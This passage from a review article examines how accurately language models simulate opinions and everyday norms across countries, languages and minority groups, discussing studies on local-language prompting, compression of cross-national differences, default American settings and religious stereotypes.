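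A likely reason is that each language shifts the ratings slightly up or down, whoever the model is simulating. These shifts affect all countries equally if every country has the same mix of languages, but they look like national differences if each country has its own language. GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable to this because it produced only small national differences. With English prompts, its persuasion ratings for 13 of the 15 countries were within 0.12 points of its overall average, while the real differences ranged from 0.78 points below average in Sweden to 1.11 above in Greece. A shift of 0.2 points would be enough to move most of the simulated countries from one side of the average to the other.

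The choice of language mattered more in another part of the test, which covered the effects on the ratings of whom the article blamed and how disadvantaged a person felt. With English prompts, GPT-3.5 got the direction of these effects right 64 percent of the time. Accuracy was significantly better than chance in ten of the 12 languages, but not in Greek and Hebrew, the only two that don't use the Latin alphabet. The researchers had expected higher accuracy in languages with a larger presence online, but found only weak correlations. This part of the test is less reliable than the national comparison, because the paper prints the article blaming immigrants under a headline that blames politicians.

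### Losses in Arabic, Persian and Turkish

Models newer than GPT-3.5 have the same problem. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, compared models' answers with survey data from 14 Arabic-speaking countries, Iran and Turkey. The October 2026 version of the study covers 26 models, including GPT-5, and 864 questions from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index. Each answer's score is 1 minus its distance from the country's average answer, measured as a fraction of the scale's length.

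Switching prompts from English to the local language lowered the score by 0.050 on average. On a question with answers from 1 to 4, that is another 0.15 points away from the national average. Nearly all the models lost accuracy, including those specialized in Arabic. Two of the Arabic models, ALLaM and FANAR, lost less than models trained mainly on English.

The loss depended on the language and on the instruction:

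| Instruction to the model | Arabic | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine being a person of this nationality | −0.016 | −0.036 | −0.054 |
| Say how an average person of this nationality would respond | −0.033 | −0.092 | −0.076 |

The headline figure of 0.050 is close to the simple average of these six numbers, so it seems to weight the three languages equally. But Persian and Turkish each represent only one of the 16 countries. For a typical Arabic-speaking country, the loss was closer to 0.025.

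### Why an earlier study found gains in Arabic

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) is often cited as evidence that a local-language prompt raises accuracy. The researchers matched 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey with Americans of the same sex, age, education, class and marital status. Four models answered 30 survey questions as each of these people, in English and in Arabic. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 against the real person's answer, with partial credit for near misses.

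The study's main results exclude every question on which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because the aim was to test whether the models could tell the two cultures apart. On the remaining questions, the American's answer is always wrong for the Egyptian, so moving away from American opinion tends to raise a model's score. If an Arabic prompt also moves the model away from answers that Egyptians and Americans share, the main results don't show that loss of accuracy.

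The gains mostly disappear in the scores for all answers, which are in an appendix. The table shows how Egypt's scores changed when the prompt was in Arabic instead of English. The last column shows the change in consistency, meaning how often a model gave the same answer when the researchers reworded the question.

| Model | Shared answers excluded | All answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
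| AceGPT | +3.34 | +3.16 | +4.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | +3.07 | +0.76 | −2.97 |
| mT0-XXL | +1.53 | −0.71 | −3.19 |
| LLaMA-2 | −3.28 | −3.95 | −5.28 |

Across the four models, the average change is a gain of 1.2 points without the shared answers and a loss of 0.2 points with them, or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest equivalent in the Middle East study is a loss of 0.016 for Arabic when models answered as a person of the named nationality. The two studies' results for Arabic differ much less than their conclusions suggest.

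The remaining difference could have several causes. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested four models, GPT-3.5 and three with 13 billion parameters, and most of the gain came from one of them, AceGPT. They predicted the answers of individual Egyptians, while Zahraei and colleagues predicted national averages. The Arabic figure from Zahraei and colleagues also covers 14 countries, and Egypt may differ from the rest.

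### The language as a cue to its speakers

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute their gains to where a model learns about a culture. Egyptians write mostly in Arabic, so Arabic text contains most of what a model can learn about their opinions, and an Arabic prompt activates the part of the model that stores it. AceGPT fits this account. Its developers trained LLaMA-2 further on Arabic and English text, which made Arabic prompts raise accuracy instead of lowering it. The further training also reduced the model's score for simulating Americans in English from 63.9 to 54.6.

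The prompt's language is a weak cue, however. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, answers orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. The model answers correctly when the question mentions Japan. The researchers also had models choose between an American and a local option, such as two first names. Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 56 percent of the time when Turkish was the only cue, and 91 percent of the time when the prompt also said that the user lived in Turkey. Adding a single culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish, closed most of the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

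To see where in the model this happens, the researchers copied its internal activity from one prompt into another. The prompt's language and the country name took effect in the same range of layers, but the language had a weaker effect. Both cues therefore seem to draw on the same information, so the language adds little once the prompt names the country.

A local-language prompt could lower accuracy by cueing the wrong population, whereas a weak cue can't explain a loss by itself. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English, even though each prompt named the country and real opinion varies considerably between them. Zahraei and colleagues examined three versions of open models and found internal features that responded to Arabic much more reliably than any feature responded to a particular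 country. *Language over Content* (2025) similarly found that a model's internal processing overlapped more for questions in the same language about different countries than for questions about the same country in different languages.

The merging of Arabic-speaking countries doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. If it did, languages tied closely to one country should lose the least, but Persian and Turkish lost more than Arabic. The merging is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare Iraq with Sudan.

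If a language cues its speakers' opinions, prompting in a population's own language should simulate its opinions more accurately than prompting in a mismatched one. GPT-3.5 showed no clear benefit from matching the language in the news experiment. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a benefit on average, though not for Russian. The cue therefore seems to exist for some models and languages, but to be too unreliable to offset whatever else changes when the prompt is in another language.

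### Weaker command of the language

The simplest explanation for the lower accuracy is that models understand Persian or Arabic less well than English. Zahraei and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation, but they can't distinguish it from a poorer grasp of the culture.

In the Egyptian study, ranking the four models by their change in consistency in Arabic gives the same order as ranking them by their change in accuracy. AceGPT, the only model that became more consistent, also had by far the largest gain in accuracy. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is only suggestive evidence that consistency and accuracy are linked. But it agrees with the finding of Rystrøm and colleagues that consistency was the best predictor of cultural fit.

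Part of the difficulty may come from how models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found that their models often received Arabic words as small fragments, even though they had built the token vocabulary from equal amounts of text in five languages. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words, which left fewer layers for working out what they meant.

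Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested which part of an Arabic prompt makes the difference. They gave the Hofstede survey to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text, as 12 Saudi and 12 otherwise identical American personas. They then measured how far the answers moved when the persona changed from American to Saudi, as a percentage of the difference between the two countries' published scores:

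| | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English persona and instructions | 103.5 | 71.6 |
| Arabic persona and instructions | 97.2 | 70.2 |

Putting the questions in Arabic reduced the movement by about 30 points, while putting the persona and instructions in Arabic reduced it by only about 4, which could be chance. In a related test, when the question was in English, Saudi personas agreed more than American ones that people should never break an organization's rules, but the two gave almost the same answer when it was in Arabic.

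This is consistent with a comprehension problem, because survey questions are harder to understand than a short description of a person. But JEV answered only one Arabic translation, the survey's official one, so that translation's wording could be responsible. The answers also weren't less accurate overall in Arabic, because JEV moved less in wrong directions as well as in the right one. In both languages, the simulated difference between Saudis and Americans was off by roughly 60 to 75 percent of the published difference.

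If poor comprehension is the main cause, the loss should shrink as models get better at a language, and disappear in languages they handle as well as English. The smaller losses of ALLaM and FANAR fit this prediction, but a study of depression fits it badly. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) asked five models which symptoms a person from a given country would have. Clinical research finds that Japanese, Chinese and Indian patients report more physical symptoms than Western ones, and the study tested whether prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi brought out this difference. These prompts helped in 15 of 30 settings. GPT-4o got worse in all six of its settings, even though it probably had a better command of these languages than the other four models, which had only seven or eight billion parameters.

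### English inside the model

Models may also do much of their processing in a form close to English, whatever language they read and write. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for evidence of this in four open models in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. A model passes text through a stack of layers and converts the output of the last one into the next word. They used the logit lens, which applies that final step to an earlier layer to show the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers before they came out in French, but grammatical words like "du" did not appear in English first.

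When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. The researchers also pushed the models toward a topic by adding a pattern of activity to a layer. Patterns derived from English sentences generally worked better than those from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like activity affects the output.

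A model could represent "family" in an English-like form and still have accurate information about what Egyptians, rather than Americans, think of family. But if a word has no close English equivalent, its local meaning could be lost when the model converts it to that form. A local-language prompt would then add a translation step without adding any information about the population, and an English prompt that names the country would do better.

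Models that rely less on English internally should then lose less accuracy from local-language prompts. Schut and colleagues did not test opinions, so their results can't show whether this is true. Evidence from other studies is slightly against it. The Arabic-specialized group in Zahraei and colleagues' study, which includes two later models from the multilingual Aya series, also lost accuracy in the local language.

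Harrasse and colleagues offer a different account of the middle layers. They trained models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share of the text from 20 to 90 percent. In the 12-layer models, the early and late layers handled particular languages, while the middle layers used much the same features for all five. Another model, trained without English, developed the same structure. Shared processing therefore doesn't require English, although the researchers accept that a model trained mostly on English may still favor it. Their models had fewer than 200 million parameters, so the result may not apply to the models people use for surveys.

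Researchers have traced failures in other languages partly to weak features in the late layers, where the model turns shared meaning into words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of this field, cites a similar finding that models contradict themselves on facts across languages because they shift late into language-specific processing. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested knowledge of mythology in 18 open models, also locates the problem at the output. It contrasts this with earlier work that found models' internal representations of less-documented cultures entangled with those of dominant ones, and notes that both problems can occur in the same model.

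If a model has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its output, a better way of drawing it out would help reduce the errors without any new training text. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. The researchers added culture-specific activity inside Gemma 2 9B and compared its writing with what it wrote when the prompt simply specified the culture. The added activity made the writing more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. It also helped when combined with such a prompt. The model could not have improved this way if it lacked the information altogether. However, the researchers tested generated text rather than survey answers.

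### Translated text and text by outsiders

The amount of text in a language is a poor guide to who wrote it. Some Arabic text online is translated from English, and some describes Arab countries from abroad. A model prompted in Arabic could draw on this material too. Conversely, AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that some Egyptians express their opinions online in English, so an English prompt can elicit views that an Arabic one might miss.

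Tests of models trained only on Arabic are useful here because these models have seen no English text. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) summarizes one such test, in which Tarek Naous and colleagues compared names, foods and other items associated with Arab and Western cultures. The Arabic-only models favored the Western items, as multilingual models did. Translated or Western-oriented Arabic text could explain that result, but English-like processing inside the model could not. In a 2025 follow-up, Naous and Wei Xu found that the gap in performance between Arab and Western items was smaller in English than in Arabic. They also found that the way models split words into tokens contributed to the problem, so text by outsiders is not the only possible cause.

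The variety of Arabic used in the prompts may lower accuracy further. Both Arabic studies used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians read in newspapers and official documents but do not speak at home. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect that Egyptian Arabic would give better results if a model were trained on enough of it. A formal prompt may lead the model to imitate news reports about Egyptians rather than Egyptians talking about their own lives.

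There is little direct evidence for this explanation, because neither study measured how much of the Arabic training text came from translators or foreigners. Researchers could settle the question by training two models on equal amounts of Arabic, one on text by local writers and the other on translations. If both did equally well with Arabic prompts, the origin of the text would not be the problem.

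### Post-training in English

Developers may also train a model to follow instructions mainly in English, and some of what it learns may not carry over to other languages. The Middle East study offers a way to check this because it used two instructions. One asked how an average person of a nationality would respond, and the other asked the model to imagine being one. The first instruction gave a higher average score than the second in English (0.694 against 0.683) but a lower one in the local languages (0.661 against 0.667).

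Models seem to gain the ability to benefit from the "average person" instruction in post-training. The instruction brought answers closer to the survey averages than the imagined identity did in 20 of the 23 post-trained models, but in none of the three base models. The models fail to use this ability in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, as one would expect if most of their post-training was in English. A clumsy translation of the instruction could also cause this failure, although bilingual speakers checked the translations.

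Zahraei and colleagues also report that on sensitive questions, models sometimes hold back answers that are closer to the survey data than the ones they give. Some errors that look like ignorance of a population may therefore come from post-training.

If English post-training is the main cause, a base model should lose little or no accuracy when the prompt changes to the local language. Existing base models are poorly suited to this test because they follow instructions badly in any language. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a base model, simulated differences between Arabic-speaking countries grew by 65.5 percent in Arabic, which the researchers attribute to its inability to process Arabic consistently. A fairer test would be to give two copies of one base model the same post-training, one in English and the other in Arabic, and compare how much accuracy each loses with Arabic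 prompts. If the copy trained in Arabic lost just as much, the language of post-training could not be the cause.

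## Everyday norms in 90 societies

Many of the experiments so far used older or smaller models, and most relied on surveys the models could have memorized. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, a September 2026 study by Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling, used newer models and newer survey data. The researchers tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate what people in 90 societies think of everyday behavior, such as laughing out loud in a library.

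The human ratings come from an earlier study, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 2023 and 2024. The study combined 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. Participants rated a random selection of these from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The results appeared in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorized them.

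Each prompt named a society and asked the model to estimate the average rating respondents there would give, rather than to answer as an individual person. The researchers averaged five answers. This kind of prompt should favor the models, because direct estimates did better than persona answers when Jang and colleagues compared the two.

### The size and the pattern of differences

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, as in compression, or about which societies are stricter. If the average ratings in three societies are −1, 0 and +1, estimates of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 rank the societies correctly but make the differences between them only 30 percent of their real size. Estimates of +1, 0 and −1 get the size of the differences right but reverse the ranking.

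To measure size, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. To measure pattern, they correlated the two sets of numbers across societies. They did both separately for each scenario and averaged the results:

| Model | Size of differences (% of measured) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Average error (points) |
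|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

All four models made societies look less than half as different as the survey did, and they were poor at identifying which ones were stricter. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the simulated differences to only 47 to 54 percent of the real ones, and the correlations between simulated and surveyed strictness to only 0.26 to 0.40.

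The high correlations within societies do not show that a model can distinguish one society from another. Eriksson and colleagues found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. Almost everyone thinks, for example, that talking is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral. A model that gave the worldwide average for every society would therefore still have a high correlation within each one. A small average error can mislead in the same way. Claude had the smallest error but the lowest correlation across societies, so it would be the best of the four models for estimating one society's norms and the worst for ranking societies.

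The models understated differences between societies but exaggerated differences between scenarios, such as a funeral and a party. Within a society, their ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's did, so the compression between societies doesn't reflect a general tendency to give cautious numbers. The study doesn't show whether the models lack information about particular societies or fail to turn it into the right numbers.

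GPT-5 did much better in an earlier test of American norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 555 Americans and found that GPT-5 came closer to the group's average than 97.8 percent of them did. Across the 90 societies, it beat only 55 percent of respondents on average, and only 5 percent in one society. The two tests used different scenarios and scales, but the contrast shows that a good result in the United States is weak evidence of accuracy in other countries.

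### Kissing, talking and change over time

The models did much better on some behaviors than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The best predictor of these differences was how often survey participants picked vulgarity as the main objection to a behavior. The researchers noticed this pattern in GPT-5's results, registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other three models.

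They suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behavior than about differences in ordinary conduct. A traveler may read a warning about kissing in public in a conservative country, but probably not one about newspapers. If this is right, the amount of text on a subject matters as well as the amount in a language. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviors.

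The models were also poor at estimating change. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had ratings of 120 scenarios from the early 2000s, and they asked the models to estimate norms now and 20 years earlier. Gemini's estimated changes correlated at 0.46 with the measured ones, and the other models' at between 0 and 0.24. Without the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which has become far more common, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.35 and the others' to about zero or slightly below. Three of the four models would therefore be of little use for detecting how norms have shifted since the last survey.

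### When models exaggerate differences instead

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models simulate 300 people per country answering questions about values and personality. Prompts that gave only the country exaggerated the differences between countries to between 184 and 501 percent of their real size, while prompts with detailed personas compressed them to between 14 and 59 percent.

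Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, while the norms study compared averages. If every simulated German answers 3 on a ten-point scale and every simulated Kenyan answers 4, the averages are one point apart, but the distributions don't overlap. Because models often repeat one answer, they can exaggerate the difference between distributions while shrinking the difference between averages. The flattening under detailed personas may also come partly from the method, which drew many of the personas' traits from the same list for every country.

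### Smaller errors in more developed societies

The models' errors were smaller in societies that score higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between error and index score ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across models, after the researchers removed each society's overall tendency to rate things higher or lower than the model did.

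Most of this gradient disappeared when they accounted for how atypical a society's norms were in the survey ratings and how widely its average ratings were spread across the 150 scenarios. The remaining effect of development was small for GPT-5 and Gemini and statistically indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

The spread of a society's ratings mattered more for the models' accuracy than how atypical its norms were. The models gave extreme ratings for every society, so they were more accurate for societies whose people also give extreme ratings. For example, a model that estimates +2 for one scenario and −2 for another is off by 0.2 points on each if the true averages are +1.8 and −1.8, but by 1 point if they are +1 and −1. However, more developed societies also tended to have more widely spread ratings (a correlation of 0.71), so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effects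 of development and spread.

Some of the narrow spread could come from careless answers, which pull averages toward the middle of the scale. Only 15,599 of the participants passed the survey's attention check, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. The comparison with the models included all participants. If careless answers were more common in less developed societies, they would make the models look worse there.

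Another analysis is more direct evidence against the idea that the models have learned the most about Western societies. The researchers measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced about 25 percent in Western societies, 28 percent in Latin America, 38 percent in Asia and 25 percent in Africa. Claude reproduced 18 percent in the West and 24 percent in Africa. The models had smaller errors in the West, but they were no better at estimating what is distinctive about Western societies than about others. A similar effect could explain part of the earlier correlation between accuracy and online text.

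### Local languages in 16 societies

For 16 societies, the researchers repeated 30 of the scenarios in a language used in the local survey. They used the survey's own translations of the scenarios and machine-translated the surrounding instructions.

| Model | Size of differences, English | Size of differences, local language | Correlation across societies, English | Correlation across societies, local language |
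|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

With English prompts, GPT-5.4's differences fell 59 percentage points short of their real size. Local-language prompts recovered 31 of those points, or about 53 percent of the shortfall. They recovered 22 percent of the shortfall for Gemini, 23 percent for GPT-5 and 69 percent for Claude. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points long, and for three of the models that reduction could be due to chance.

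Local-language prompts doubled the size of the differences Claude estimated between societies but improved their accuracy much less, and many of the added differences were wrong. For each point by which a society was stricter or more lenient than the survey average, Claude's estimate moved 0.33 points in the same direction with English prompts and 0.45 points with local-language prompts.

### Four societies in four languages

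To find out what the added variation consisted of, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. This provides the mismatched-language control missing from Liu's study. The table uses the same measure as above, where 1 would mean that a model fully reproduced the real differences:

| Model | English for all four | Best other single language for all four | Each society in its own language |
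|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.32 (Portuguese) | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.39 (German) | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 (Portuguese) | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.53 (Portuguese) | 0.53 |

Using each society's own language instead of English improved accuracy in only two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Those gains were no larger than their standard errors, so they are weak evidence of improvement. For every model, using some single language for all four societies worked at least as well, or nearly as well, as matching the language to the society. Choosing the best single language after seeing the results somewhat inflates its accuracy, but these results show no sign that a society's own language gives a model special knowledge of its norms.

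The differences grew larger for other reasons. Claude's grew in any of the four languages, even when all four societies shared the same one, and this effect accounted for more than half of its increase. GPT-5.4's grew only when each society had a different language, which fits the language-specific shifts in ratings that Kwok and colleagues' results suggest.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain differences between their answers. None of the models recovered those differences. For each point of real difference, their estimates differed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, where a negative number means the wrong direction. The comparison left out kissing, the behavior GPT-5 handled best, because the Saudi survey did not include it. Still,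 the result is consistent with Zahraei and colleagues' finding that models merge Arabic-speaking countries.

### Default answers and the models' picture of America

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society and compared these default answers with each model's estimates for the 90 named societies. The defaults of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to their estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and Britain were also among the closest matches. The models did not match the United States because they treated it as a typical country, since its estimated norms ranked between 40th and 81st in closeness to the average of the other societies.

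But when the researchers compared the default answers with people's actual survey responses, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. The models seem to default to an American setting when the prompt names none, but they simulate American norms inaccurately. A default answer can therefore reflect an assumed American setting without representing Americans, as was also the case with Durmus's question about democracy and the economy.

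Evidence from inside models supports the first half of this. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the internal activity of three smaller open models changed when a prompt about a situation, such as receiving a gift, named a country. Of the 75 countries tested, the United States changed it least in all three models. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched published descriptions of norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points. The comparison used written descriptions rather than survey answers, so it again measures agreement with what people write about a country.

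Not all models default to American views. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the cultural values of eight models with those of six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 was close to every country except the United States. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested subjective concepts and found that no model's default was closest to the United States. Qwen-32B's default was closest to China.

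### Student samples and the step from norms to opinions

The survey is a weaker benchmark than the World Values Survey because researchers recruited participants by email, social media and other convenient means, and on average 70 percent of a society's sample were students. Asking GPT-5 to estimate the norms of university students instead of people in general raised the correlation between its estimates and the students' answers across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30. So the models' poor results don't come simply from estimating the wrong age group.

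The samples could still be unrepresentative in other ways. On belief in God and two other sets of values, their averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of nationally representative surveys. A model with perfect information about national populations might therefore have scored well below 1 on this benchmark. It would probably still have scored far above 0.33, unless the samples are much less representative on everyday norms than on values.

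Everyday norms also differ from political opinions. Whether it is acceptable to eat on a bus is rarely debated in public, and societies differ less on it than on divorce or homosexuality. Models may have more information about contested subjects, as the results for kissing suggest. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages for the 27 EU countries correlated with the survey's at 0.63 and 0.65 on two outcomes, about twice the best average correlation in the norms study.

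Compression also appears in social and political attitudes. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* tested two small open models on 42 questions in 30 European countries. In the main model's answers, the differences between countries were 22 to 28 percent of their real size, depending on how much detail the prompt included about each person. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbors estimated its opinions with less than a third of the model's error.

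## Minority-language speakers within a country

A model can simulate a country accurately and still misrepresent a minority within it. Suppose 88 percent of a country's people speak the majority language, and 60 percent of them support a policy. The other 12 percent speak a minority language, and 30 percent of them support the policy. National support is then 0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 30 = 56.4 percent. A model that predicts 60 percent support in both groups is off by 3.6 points for the country and 30 points for the minority.

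The table compares this model with three others. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| What the model does | Answer for majority | Answer for minority | National error | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the majority's answer | 60 | 60 | 3.6 | 0 | 30 |
| Gives everyone the national average | 56.4 | 56.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 60 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 30 |
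| Gets the difference right but the level wrong | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model that gives everyone the national average scores perfectly at the national level, even though it erases the difference between majority- and minority-language speakers. A model that doubles this difference misestimates it by exactly the same amount, so researchers have to check the direction of the errors to tell the two models apart.

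If a model simulates the majority's opinions accurately, its national error is its error for the minority multiplied by the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 5 percent, an error of 30 points would change the national figure by only 1.5 points. A survey of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so comparing the model's national figure with the survey's could not reveal the problem.

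### Religion and language in Asia

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models on India, Sri Lanka and ten countries and territories in East and Southeast Asia, using three Pew Research Center surveys about religion and society as the benchmark. They prompted the models in English for all 12 places and in one local language for nine of them. They used more than one local language for the other three: Malay and Chinese for Malaysia, Sinhala and Tamil for Sri Lanka, and Malay, Chinese and Tamil for Singapore.

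Pew had interviewed people in local languages but published the questions only in English, so the researchers hired translators. As a result, the models answered questions worded somewhat differently from those the respondents had heard. The researchers compared each model's answers with the national survey results using the method of Santurkar and colleagues.

They conclude that models represent public opinion well in general but do worse on religion. These are the Wasserstein alignment scores for the two main models, with questions sorted by keywords:

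| Questions about | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 0.952 | 0.946 |
| Other nonreligious subjects | 0.928 | 0.895 |
| Demographics, such as age, region and language | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Religion | 0.902 | 0.899 |

The paper describes religion as the lowest category, but in its own figures GPT-4o mini scored lower on demographic questions and Gemini scored lower on other nonreligious subjects. The main comparison, about 95 percent for nonreligious questions against 90 percent for religious ones, uses the same numbers as the row for government and politics. The models did worse on religion than on politics, but religion doesn't stand out from the other subjects. The paper also doesn't compare the scores with those of a random respondent, who can score close to 0.9 on some questions.

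The researchers report that, for three smaller open models, local-language prompts consistently brought answers on religious questions closer to the survey results. They give detailed results for one place per model. On both measures in the table, lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model, place and local language | Jensen-Shannon, English | Jensen-Shannon, local | Hellinger, English | Hellinger, local |
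|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea, Korean | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The Hellinger distance hardly changed. Both measures compare the same pairs of distributions and normally rise and fall together, so an improvement in only one is weak evidence. The paper's discussion is also more cautious than its results section and includes the caveat that local languages sometimes widened the gaps.

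A bigger limitation for minorities is that Sinhala, Chinese and Korean are the majority languages of these places, so the improvements don't show whether a Tamil prompt helps to simulate Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka. Comparing the Tamil answers with the national survey doesn't show this either, because most Sri Lankans are Buddhist, while most of the country's Tamil speakers are Hindu or Muslim. A Tamil prompt that perfectly reproduced Tamil speakers' religious views would move the model away from the national result and lower its score. In the example above, a minority-language prompt that returned the minority's true 30 percent would be 26.4 points off the national figure.

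The test of India has a similar gap. Its only local language was Hindi, although more than half of Indians have a different first language.

### Stereotypes about religious minorities

*Mind the Gap* also concludes that models misrepresent religious minorities in particular. Its evidence comes from stereotype tests, which did not compare a model's answers with those of a minority's members. In one test, IndiBias, a model reads positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious groups and picks the more plausible ones. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a ranking method from chess, and subtracted each group's positive rating from its negative one. A result above zero means the model found negative scenarios about the group relatively more plausible.

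For GPT-4o mini, the highest figures were for Shia Muslims (+28.9), Sunni Muslims (+23.3), Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5). Hindus, the majority, had the lowest (−13.0). But some small minorities were also below zero, including Sufis (−10.1), Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0), so the pattern is not simply a preference for the majority. The differences are modest, since a 29-point lead on the usual chess rating scale means winning about 54 percent of the time.

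In a second test, run in six languages, the models chose which of two sentences about a religious group was more socially acceptable. GPT-4o mini chose the sentence that went against the stereotype about 92 percent of the time. Gemini's rate was lower, at about 68 percent, partly because it often gave no valid answer, especially in Vietnamese.

These results matter for anyone who uses the models to write about minorities, but they are poor evidence of how accurately the models simulate opinions. A model could treat negative stories about Shia Muslims as plausible and still estimate correctly how many of them pray every day, or it could reject every stereotype and still estimate their views on schools or taxes poorly.

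### When the country's name outweighs the person

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* suggests that describing each person in detail can fail to solve the problem, because the model relies on the country's name and makes little use of the other details. The study took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, a survey of social and political attitudes, and described them to two small open models using up to 20 traits. These included birthplace, citizenship, region, income and membership of a group that faces discrimination, but not language.

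Naming a respondent's country in the prompt made the simulated country averages resemble the real ones, and it worked just as well when the prompt included no personal traits. Adding more traits did not consistently improve the averages, and details about politics, education and income sometimes made them less accurate. When the prompt named the wrong country, the averages matched the respondents' real countries less well than when it named no country, which shows that the model was using the label.

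Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to people's real answers, with a median correlation of at most 0.03. A simple statistical model using five demographic traits reached 0.21, so the traits did contain usable information. Running one simulation twice showed that about 95 percent of the variation in simulated answers between people in the same country was random.

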